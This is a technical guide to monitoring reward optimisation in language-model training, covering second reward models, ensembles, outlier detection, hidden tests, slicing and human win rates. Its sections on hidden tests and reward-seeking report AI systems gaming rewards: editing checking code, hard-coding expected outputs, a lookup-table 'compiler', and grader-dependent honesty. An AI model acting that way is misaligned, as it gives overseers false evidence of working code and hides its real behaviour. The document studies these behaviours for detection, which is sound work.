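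Many comparisons will produce some false alarms. With ten tests at each of 20 checkpoints and a threshold of 2.6 standard errors, a developer should expect about one false alarm. The developer can check any alarm on a second set of problems, kept in reserve, before acting on it.

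## Signs that the reward model is being exploited

A fall in test scores, like the one in DeepSeek's run, could mean that a policy is exploiting the reward or that it is forgetting a skill. Developers can look for exploitation more directly by checking the reward against other reward models, against the answers in its training data or, when the reward comes from automatic tests, against tests that the policy never sees.

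### Why testing the reward model beforehand isn't enough

Ideally, a developer would find a reward model's flaws before training a policy against it, which benchmarks are meant to help with. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets credit for scoring the better answer higher.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy on existing benchmarks predicts how good the resulting policy will be. They used 14 reward models for mathematics, where correctness determines which answer is better, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Benchmark accuracy predicted the results only weakly, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* had also found.

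Accuracy on a benchmark can fail to predict overoptimisation, partly because of how the benchmark's answers were chosen. In RewardBench's maths section, people wrote the better answers and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the worse ones, which tend to be longer. A reward model can often rank such pairs correctly from style alone. Kim and colleagues measured each reward model's overoptimisation as the area between the proxy-reward and true-quality curves in best-of-n sampling, divided by the area under the true-quality curve. Accuracy on the RewardBench pairs explained 3 per cent of the variation in overoptimisation for one policy and 1 per cent for another. When the researchers instead compared three correct solutions with three incorrect ones, all drawn from a range of models, accuracy explained 94 and 84 per cent.

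Better benchmarks can help a developer choose a reward model, at least for mathematics. But a benchmark measures average accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while training pushes the policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates most. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 answers per reward model to measure overoptimisation directly, and they covered only best-of-n sampling. A developer still has to watch what the policy writes during training.

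### A second reward model

One way to detect exploitation is to score the policy's answers with a reward model that was not used to train it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's preference comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimised policies against the models from the training half and, throughout, scored the answers with models from the test half. The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the two scores agreed closely at first, but the test model later gave lower scores than the training model, though larger reward models were harder to exploit.

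Because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero, a developer should compare gains over the reference model's answers to the same prompts. Suppose a typical answer has gained 3.0 points according to the training model and 1.8 according to the test model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gains predict that it would beat the reference model's answer 95 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively. Some gap is inevitable, because optimisation favours answers that the training model happens to overrate. If the test score is still rising, the gap alone is no reason to stop optimising. A test score that levels off or falls while the training score keeps rising is much stronger evidence of exploitation.

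This check needs no new human labels, and scoring a checkpoint's answers a second time takes little compute. The main drawback is that it leaves fewer comparisons for training. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, holding out half of the comparisons would lower the safe KL budget only slightly. Holding out a smaller share leaves more for training but makes the test model less accurate.

Splitting one dataset reveals only the errors that depend on which comparisons fell in which half. Both halves reflect the same labellers' habits, the same kinds of prompts and answers from the same models. If the labellers favoured long answers, both reward models will probably overrate length, and both scores will rise as the policy learns to pad its answers. Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments are inconclusive for this reason.

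"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a gap in its comparison data. For harmful prompts, labellers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little information about what an excellent response would look like. Some early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. A second reward model trained on the other half of the comparisons would have had the same gap.

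Another plot in the paper helps with this problem. It compares the reward model's scores for the policy's answers with its scores for the answers in the preference data. The policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The plot takes almost no work to repeat at each checkpoint and shows where the reward model is extrapolating. It will also give false alarms, because a policy that has really improved should score near the top too.

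A second reward model trained on different data is likely to share fewer errors with the first. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta checked its reward models against a more general one trained on a variety of open-source preference datasets. The scores did not diverge, and Meta suggested that repeatedly updating its models might have helped prevent this. The reward models could still have had the same flaw, but three annotators also rated answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings matched the reward scores well, which makes a serious shared flaw less likely.

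Human ratings don't always match the reward model's scores. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of Anthropic's policies, they found large improvements during training, but these differed in size from the reward models' predictions.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A developer with several reward models can measure how much their scores for each answer differ. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can give very different scores once a policy's answers move away from that data. A policy trained against one reward model might show no improvement when scored by another, even though both reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

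Suppose a developer trains a policy against model A and keeps three other models as monitors. Two answers might receive these scores, measured as gains over the reference model's answer:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that exploits a quirk of A | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.77 |
| Padded answer that all four overrate | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

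Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can expose a quirk in one of them, but if they all overrate padding, their scores agree and a padded answer looks unusually safe. Eisenstein and colleagues observed several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles failed to prevent because every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model.

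Those experiments used the ensemble's combined score as the reward. This reduces overoptimisation but makes the ensemble less useful as a monitor, because training then favours answers that the members all overrate, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is good. A developer who wants both benefits needs to keep at least one reward model out of the reward and use it for monitoring.

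Disagreement also produces false alarms, because the models may disagree about a good answer that is unlike anything in their training data. Calculating the spread needs no extra human labels, but people have to read some of the answers to find out what a high spread means. Four reward models also take about four times as much compute to train and run as one. Pretraining each model separately takes far more, unless the developer can build on existing models from different organisations.

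### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

A developer can also get a warning from a single reward model by looking at more than its final score. A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, before scoring it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) designed a reward model called InfoRM in which exploitative answers tend to have unusual representations.

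InfoRM passes each answer through a narrow layer, typically of 128 or 256 numbers, before scoring it. Each number comes with some random noise, so the layer describes an answer as a set of bell curves. For each pair of answers, training maximises

log P(chosen answer preferred) − β × KL(representation, standard bell curves)

with the KL term added up over both answers. The first term rewards the model for predicting what people prefer. The second charges it for every detail it keeps about an answer, so it has a reason to drop details that don't help with the prediction. The setting that worked best was β = 0.1.

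The detection method then has four steps:

1. The reference model and the policy answer a set of prompts, and InfoRM produces a representation s of each answer.
2. The developer calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference model's representations. For each of the policy's answers, the squared Mahalanobis distance is d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), which measures how far the answer is from the mean relative to the normal variation in each direction.
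3. If the reference model's representations follow a bell curve in many dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. This gives the probability p that an ordinary answer would be at least as far away.
4. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers with p below a threshold such as 0.01.

Suppose two numbers in the representation vary independently, and normally have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², in the first number and 25 in the second. Ordinary distance would treat the two shifts as equal. In a comparison on one model and dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploitative answers from normal ones. With 128 numbers, d² averages 128 for ordinary answers, and the 1 per cent threshold is about 168.

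Chance alone would therefore produce a MOP of 1 per cent. The real baseline may be higher, because Miao and colleagues discard the reference model's most extreme answers before estimating μ and Σ. A developer can find the baseline by calculating MOP for a fresh set of the reference model's answers.

The researchers tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward hacking if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic. These answers consistently had much larger distances than the policy's other answers. When the researchers trained policies against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, while the win rate over the reference model, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. Stopping a Llama 2 run when MOP indicated reward hacking produced a better policy than training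 with a KL penalty.

InfoRM also shows that reward models with nearly equal benchmark accuracy can produce policies that GPT-4 rates very differently. For Mistral 7B, the standard reward model correctly ranked 73.7 per cent of held-out helpfulness comparisons and InfoRM 73.6 per cent. Yet GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM to the one trained with the standard model in 75.5 per cent of comparisons and called 15.9 per cent ties, for a win rate of 83 per cent.

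The evidence for MOP is narrower than the number of datasets suggests. GPT-4, rather than human raters, labelled the exploitative answers and supplied the win rates. It checked for three familiar kinds of failure, so the results don't show whether flattery or confident falsehoods would also be outliers. Miao and colleagues also propose training with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance itself, which kept MOP low. This is partly because MOP is calculated from that distance, so a developer who uses the penalty needs a different monitor.

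MOP needs no human labels beyond the preference data used to train InfoRM. Once the developer has stored μ and Σ, calculating the distances takes little compute compared with running InfoRM on the answers. The developer has to train an InfoRM model because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably indicate exploitation, but can use it only as a monitor while the policy trains against another reward model. False alarms are likely if the prompts change or if the policy adopts a useful style that the reference model never used, so people should read a sample of the outliers before stopping a run.

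### The gap between rewarded tests and hidden tests

Exploitation can be much easier to establish when the reward comes from automatic tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which the policy has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The policy can edit two files, one with the puzzle and a space for the solution, and another with the code that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code reports success. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, is 1 only if the solution solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

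Of eight models trained directly on the proxy reward, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of these examples contained cheating that had passed the automatic check. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles when it always chose the most probable next token, almost always by changing the checking code. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning but hardly cheated. A low hack rate at the start of a run is therefore weak evidence that it will stay low.

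Cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers showed the policy up to three test cases for each problem and hid the rest. A GPT-5-nano monitor classed 3 per cent of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests as cheating, compared with 38 per cent after reinforcement learning. Here the policy mostly copied expected outputs into its programs instead of altering the tests.

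Khalifa and colleagues count only programs that pass the visible tests because a failed program earns no reward. The choice of denominator can change the apparent trend. Suppose an early checkpoint passes the visible tests 100 times in 1,000 attempts, 20 of them by cheating, while a later one passes 600 times in 1,000, 60 of them by cheating. Cheating has risen from 2 to 6 per cent of all attempts but fallen from 20 to 10 per cent of successes. The share of attempts shows how common cheating is, while the share of successes shows how much a passing result can be trusted.

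Khalifa and colleagues don't treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as proof of hacking, because the program may contain an ordinary bug. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking more broadly and measures it as the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. Its 30 large programming tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each required feature separately, and the hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check whether it can join two tables, while a hidden test might check whether it can join them, group the results and filter the groups.

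Coding agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but often did far worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

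In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a C "compiler" that compiled nothing and instead looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher. The agents' weights never changed in these experiments, so selection by score was enough to favour an exploit, as it is in best-of-n sampling.

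Such deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the parts did not work together. Calling that reward hacking obscures the fact that the two problems need different fixes. A developer can block a lookup table and remove similar examples from the training data, but the database needs better engineering. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

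Hidden tests are often harder than visible ones, so even a policy that isn't exploiting the visible tests may start with a gap between its two pass rates. A widening gap during training is more informative than its size at any one checkpoint. If the visible pass rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent while the hidden rate stays at 45, the policy has learned something that doesn't carry over to the hidden tests. Finding out what it learned still requires reading a sample of its programs.

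Exploiting a learned preference score usually leaves less definite evidence than cheating on a coding task. In code, a table of memorised outputs is visible, an edited test file shows up when files are compared before and after the attempt, and hidden tests have correct results to check against. If a reward model overrates a confident tone, it adds a little unearned reward to thousands of answers, none of which is clearly a cheat. There is no answer key for what each answer should have scored, and a second reward model only provides another estimate.

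Hidden tests need no preference labels and are usually cheap to run, but somebody has to write them and keep them secret. Long programming tasks are an exception, and SpecBench's 2,046 runs cost $38,904 in model fees. An automatic monitor for cheating needs some human labels to check its accuracy. In Countdown-Code, Cohen's kappa between the monitor and human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a developer repeatedly chooses checkpoints by their hidden-test scores, the tests gradually become another optimisation target.

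### Measuring reward-seeking

All these methods test for exploitation after it has begun to affect the policy's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, proposes measuring reward-seeking, which might precede exploitation. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Such behaviour doesn't always involve exploiting a flaw, and a model can exploit one out of habit without reasoning about a grader.

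To measure the tendency, the researchers make two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tune them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer who prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the first copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 35 per cent, the "grader gap" is 45 percentage points. Including a developer who disagrees with the grader helps to rule out that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

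In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, the grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without that tool.

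The researchers tested the measure on models that others had trained to hack rewards. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 86 points, while the unmodified model had a gap of 33. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller change. These results suggest that the measure detects a real tendency, but they don't show that a rising gap predicts exploitation in a live run, or how large a gap should cause concern. A rule that treated every positive gap as a problem would wrongly flag the unmodified gpt-oss-120b.

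The method needs no human preference labels, but each measurement requires fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint and testing both, so it suits occasional audits better than routine monitoring. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training. One reason is that a strongly reward-seeking model may behave well in safety tests only because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

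## Slices: the same measures for separate groups of prompts

Reward optimisation can improve a policy's answers to most prompts while damaging its answers to the rest, and an average over all prompts can hide the damage. Suppose 80 per cent of prompts are ordinary chat and 20 per cent are about coding. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so at first it wins 50 per cent of comparisons with that model in both groups. At a later checkpoint, it wins 55 per cent on chat and 44 per cent on coding. The overall win rate is

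0.80 × 55 + 0.20 × 44 = 52.8 per cent

This looks like progress, although programmers now get worse answers than before training.

A slice is a group of prompts that share an attribute. A developer can calculate refusal rate, response length, accuracy or win rate separately for each slice, as OpenAI did when it split its goblin counts by personality setting. In *CASPER*, a method for testing software built on language models, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue that slices are the right level for detecting regressions, because one failed prompt may be due to chance and an overall score doesn't show what went wrong. Under the rule they take from earlier work, a new version fails if its performance on any slice drops below a threshold. Responses to individual prompts can still get worse while the slice's average holds steady.

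### Choosing and labelling the slices

Developers should define slices before training, because anyone who has seen the results can draw the boundaries, even by accident, around an unusually good or bad patch of prompts. These attributes are a reasonable starting point:

| Attribute | Example slices | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Chat, coding, summarising | Classifier that reads the prompt |
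| Language | English, Hindi, mixed | Language-detection software |
| Difficulty | Reference model solves under 30%, 30–80%, over 80% | Fresh answers from the reference model |
| Risk area | Biology, self-harm, none | Classifier, with human review |
| Conversation length | One, two to five, or more user turns | Count of turns |
| User setting | Personality, product, system prompt | Usage records |

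Separating tasks matters partly because people want different things from different kinds of answer. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, had GPT-4o-mini sort Chatbot Arena prompts into science and technical questions, writing and chat, and everything else. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on the writing prompts and losing on the technical ones. A policy that became more playful during training could therefore win more often on writing prompts and less often on technical ones. Prompts also need to be split by language, because *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) found that a larger model did better than a smaller one across much of the range of prompts but still scored poorly on most multilingual ones.

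Labelling errors make slices look more alike than they are. If 30 per cent of the prompts labelled "coding" are really chat, the measured coding win rate in the example is 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 55, or 47.3 per cent, which hides more than half of the six-point fall. People should therefore check a random sample from every slice, along with some prompts that the classifier left out. Software can reduce this work by selecting the examples with the least certain predictions for a person to label. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on errors in detecting toxic comments. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 per cent of the available labels.

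After checking the labels, the developer should freeze both the prompts and the weight of each slice. With W_s for the win rate on slice s and w_s for its weight, the overall win rate is

W = Σ w_s W_s, where the weights add up to 1

If the weights follow live traffic, W can rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose the chat win rate falls from 55 to 54.5 per cent and the coding win rate from 44 to 43.5, while coding falls from 20 to 10 per cent of traffic. W rises from 52.8 to 53.4 per cent, but with the original weights it would have fallen to 52.3. When traffic has changed so much that the old weights are no longer relevant, the developer can choose new ones and recalculate the results for earlier checkpoints.

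### Why slices should depend only on the prompt

Training changes the policy's responses, so a slice defined by a response may contain different prompts at each checkpoint. For example, suppose an early checkpoint answers 1,000 factual questions, 600 easy and 400 hard. It gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 70 per cent. A later checkpoint has learned no new facts but declines 300 of the hard questions. It still gets 90 per cent of the easy questions and 40 per cent of the remaining hard ones right, which is 580 out of 700, or 83 per cent. A developer who looked only at answered questions would see a 13-point gain that came entirely from the refusals.

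Social scientists call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results by selecting or adjusting for something the experiment may have changed. Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which election officials received emails asking how to vote. They answered 70.5 per cent of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8 per cent from senders with Latino names. The study then compared how friendly the replies were. But if the officials who ignored Latino senders would have written the least friendly replies, leaving them out makes the treatment of Latino senders look friendlier than it was.

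A win rate or average length that excludes refusals has the same weakness whenever the refusal rate changes. One remedy is to compare two checkpoints only on prompts that both answered and to report refusals separately. Both are then measured on the same prompts, but the result applies only to those prompts. Dunlap and colleagues similarly compared the style of two models' maths solutions only on problems that both had solved. GPT-4o won 76 per cent of those comparisons, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would win on all the problems.

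Slicing by conversation length needs particular care in live use, because a policy that gives poor first answers may cause longer conversations, so the number of turns is partly a result of training. A frozen prompt set avoids this problem because the earlier turns are fixed text and every checkpoint continues from the same point.

### How many comparisons a slice needs

For a win rate p measured on n comparisons, the approximate 95 per cent margin is

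margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 200 coding comparisons and a win rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 6.9 points. The interval around the coding win rate of 44 per cent runs from about 37 to 51. Because this includes 50 per cent, a developer could dismiss the fall as chance. A real fall from 50 to 44 per cent would be statistically significant in only about 40 per cent of samples this size.

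Solving the formula for n gives the number of comparisons needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A margin of three points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070, comparisons. Halving the margin takes four times as many. With 1,070 comparisons, a real fall of three points would reach significance only about half the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the developer has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number to about 2,180.

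If coding makes up a fifth of a random sample, the developer would have to collect 5,350 comparisons to get 1,070 on coding. Sampling coding prompts at a higher rate and correcting the overall figure with the fixed weights takes fewer comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, 200 of them on coding, the margins are 6.9 points for coding and 3.1 for the overall win rate. Raising the coding share to 500 narrows the coding margin to 4.4 points and widens the overall one only to 3.6. But 40 slices with a three-point margin each would still take almost 43,000 comparisons, more than most developers could ask people to make at every checkpoint. Developers can use automatic measures such as length and test accuracy on many slices, and concentrate human comparisons on a few.

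### False alarms among many slices

If a developer tests 40 slices at the 5 per cent level and none has really changed, the expected number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. A rule that rejects a checkpoint for a significant fall on any slice would therefore reject many good ones.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of slices and counts only p-values below 0.00125. (A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if nothing had really changed.) This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real changes. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With V for the number of false alarms and R for the total number of alarms, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable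 Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, define it as

FDR = average of V / max(R, 1)

The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p_k ≤ k × q / m

and flags the first k slices, where q is the false discovery rate the developer will accept. With 40 slices and q = 0.10, the five smallest p-values might be:

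| Rank k | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 |

If all the other p-values are above 0.10, the procedure flags three slices. Testing each slice at 5 per cent would flag five, and the Bonferroni correction would flag one.

The guarantee behind this procedure can fail when results depend on one another in complicated ways, as they may when a Spanish coding prompt belongs to two slices. Madras and colleagues use a version that works under any dependence. It converts each p-value into an "e-value", for example κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, and flags the k largest e-values if k times the smallest of them is at least m/q. This makes the method less sensitive. With κ = 0.5, the smallest p-value in the table becomes an e-value of 25, but flagging a single result would require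 at least 400, and the basic version of the e-value method flags none of the five.

A developer may accept more false alarms on slices where a missed regression would be dangerous, such as medical advice. It makes sense to name a few such slices in advance, give them larger samples and test them separately from the rest.

### Shrinking small slices towards the average

The slice with the worst result usually looks worse than it is, because selecting it partly selects for bad luck. If 40 unchanged slices had 200 comparisons each, the lowest win rate among them would average about 42 per cent, which is worse than the coding result in the example. In *Measurement Under Selection*, for example, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables and compared its error rates on questions with and without various properties. Among the patterns they later confirmed,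 the three largest gaps on the first half of the questions were 67, 55 and 44 percentage points. On the other half, those gaps shrank to 48, 42 and 34 points, while the three smaller gaps all grew.

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each slice's result towards the overall mean, and it moves small slices furthest:

adjusted rate = overall rate + B × (slice rate − overall rate)

B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

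SE is the standard error of the slice's win rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true win rates across slices. A developer can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed slice rates and subtracting the average SE². If τ is four points, an observed coding win rate of 44 per cent gives these adjusted rates:

| Coding comparisons | SE (points) | B | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
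| 25 | 10.0 | 0.14 | 51.6% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 47.9% |
| 1,070 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 45.1% |

The evidence for shrinkage comes mainly from medicine, where researchers ask whether a drug works equally well for different groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) considers trials with about 10 to 30 groups defined in advance. It lists imprecise estimates and over-interpretation of extreme ones among the usual problems. In the simulated trials of *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), unadjusted group results had the largest average error. Using the overall result for every group was more accurate, except when the groups differed strongly.

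That exception matters for language models. If training ruins a policy's answers in one rarely used language, shrinkage will make the slice look nearly normal, because the formula treats most of a small slice's deviation as noise. The adjusted rate is useful for estimating the size of a typical change. If harm in a slice would be serious, a developer should also check the unadjusted rate and collect more comparisons if it is low.

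### Finding slices nobody thought of

Developers can't list every group of prompts that training might affect. They can find others by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and grouping nearby prompts into clusters. *EvalTree* (2025) has a language model describe the skill that each test question requires. It then clusters the descriptions repeatedly to form a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones, and calculates the evaluated model's performance at every branch. The groups therefore don't depend on how that model answered.

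Slice-discovery algorithms also use the model's errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents one for images and medical recordings. The algorithm converts the examples into embeddings and looks for groups similar in both content and the kind of mistake the model makes. A setting, γ, controls how much the errors count relative to the content. The algorithm then describes each group with the phrase whose embedding matches it best. The researchers built 1,235 test cases with known problem slices, such as a rare subtype of an image category. Domino found the right slice in 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Since it missed nearly two thirds, a developer should use such a tool to add to the predefined slices, not replace them.

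Newer systems use a language model to describe how two models' responses differ. In VibeCheck, GPT-4o reads small batches of paired responses and suggests differences, such as "formal" against "friendly". Two other models then score new pairs on these differences, with each pair shown in both orders. The system drops any difference on which the two scoring models rarely agree, or which barely separates the models being compared. When it compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, it used the remaining differences to predict which model had written a response, and was right 80 per cent of the time. It predicted which response users preferred only 61 per cent of the time. Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeated runs can produce different lists of differences.

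Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a similar method on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They drew possible differences from 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge checked these on 500 others. One possible difference was that the newer preview version used more tables. They confirmed this by counting tables directly, without a judge. The share of responses containing one had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

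Kempf and colleagues separately report how often a suggested behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the right model. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, harmful advice appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the test comparisons (17 of 500), but it always came from the fine-tuned model. An average over all the prompts would barely show a change that rare. The method also missed a behaviour planted in another model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could reveal this.

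### Confirming a discovery on fresh data

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) clustered prompts by meaning. For each cluster, a language model read about 20 pairs of responses and suggested one difference between the two models being compared. A second language model then scored how well responses to other prompts from that cluster matched the description, without being told which model had written each response. The suggestion passed if the scores separated the two compared models' responses after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction with q = 0.05.

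One test compared a Llama 3 model before and after edits to ten facts. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but the new method showed that the edited model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. The capital of Albania was among the edited facts. In another test, a model trained to forget Harry Potter showed no confirmed differences in 135 clusters of questions about personality and values. On prompts that asked it to complete statements about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 suggested differences were confirmed, mostly describing vaguer or less accurate answers. These differences were small. Given one response from each model, the scores would order the two correctly about 59 per cent of the time. None of the tests compared checkpoints from a reward-optimisation run.

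Without a check of this kind, most discoveries may be false. Madras and colleagues tested several methods that use language models to find patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. They retested each finding on 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates of roughly 40 to 95 per cent. Reserving half of the queries for a statistical test lowered the rates to around the 10 per cent target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36 per cent on average.

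Small samples make confirmation much harder. Repantis and colleagues required a pattern to stand out from randomly shuffled versions of the data and then reappear, with a gap of at least 10 points, in held-back questions. In simulations with no real patterns, this method reported a false one in 2.6 to 8.5 per cent of audits, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 per cent for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check, so the simpler procedure looks preferable. Their method also rarely found moderate real differences. With 115 to 160 questions in total, it confirmed a true five-point gap in error rates in at most 1 per cent of simulations and a 15-point gap in fewer than 10 per cent.

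## Human win rate: how it is measured and what it misses

The slice calculations took each win rate as given, but a win rate also depends on which prompts people saw when comparing responses, what instructions they followed and how long they had to decide.

### Running a comparison

A developer starts by drawing prompts at random from the kinds of request the model will serve, leaving out any that appeared in training. The baseline is usually the reference model or the version already in use. It should stay the same for the whole run and use the same system prompt and sampling settings as the policy, because otherwise the win rate will partly measure differences in those settings.

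Raters should not know which model wrote which answer. Even when the names are hidden, an answer can reveal its model by mentioning its maker or appearing noticeably faster. Lambert notes that users can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too quickly, so it is safer to show both answers at once. The software should also choose at random which answer goes on the left. If raters tend to favour that side, random placement spreads the advantage across both models, and evaluators can measure the tendency if they record the placements.

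The labellers' instructions define what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, whether it was clear and accurate, and whether it suited the post's purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to the qualities listed first. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook. Labellers also had paid training, and the researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers had been happy with summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

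Lambert mentions an unsettled question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. That person knows best what the prompt was for, but is also the most likely to be swayed by a flattering answer.

Rating forms differ in how they handle ties. Some offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early eight-point scale forced a choice. A rater who sees no difference but has to choose may pick at random, which adds noise, or, worse, pick by length or position. Leaving ties out of the calculation exaggerates the lead. With 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses, the win rate is 55 per cent if a tie counts as half a win and 60 per cent if ties are left out.

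Some comparisons should go to several raters, to show how often they agree. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but drew 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so this is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.44. Using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The researchers agreed with one another about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 65 to 80 per cent of the time on others. This suggests that many disagreements arise because one reader has noticed something another missed.

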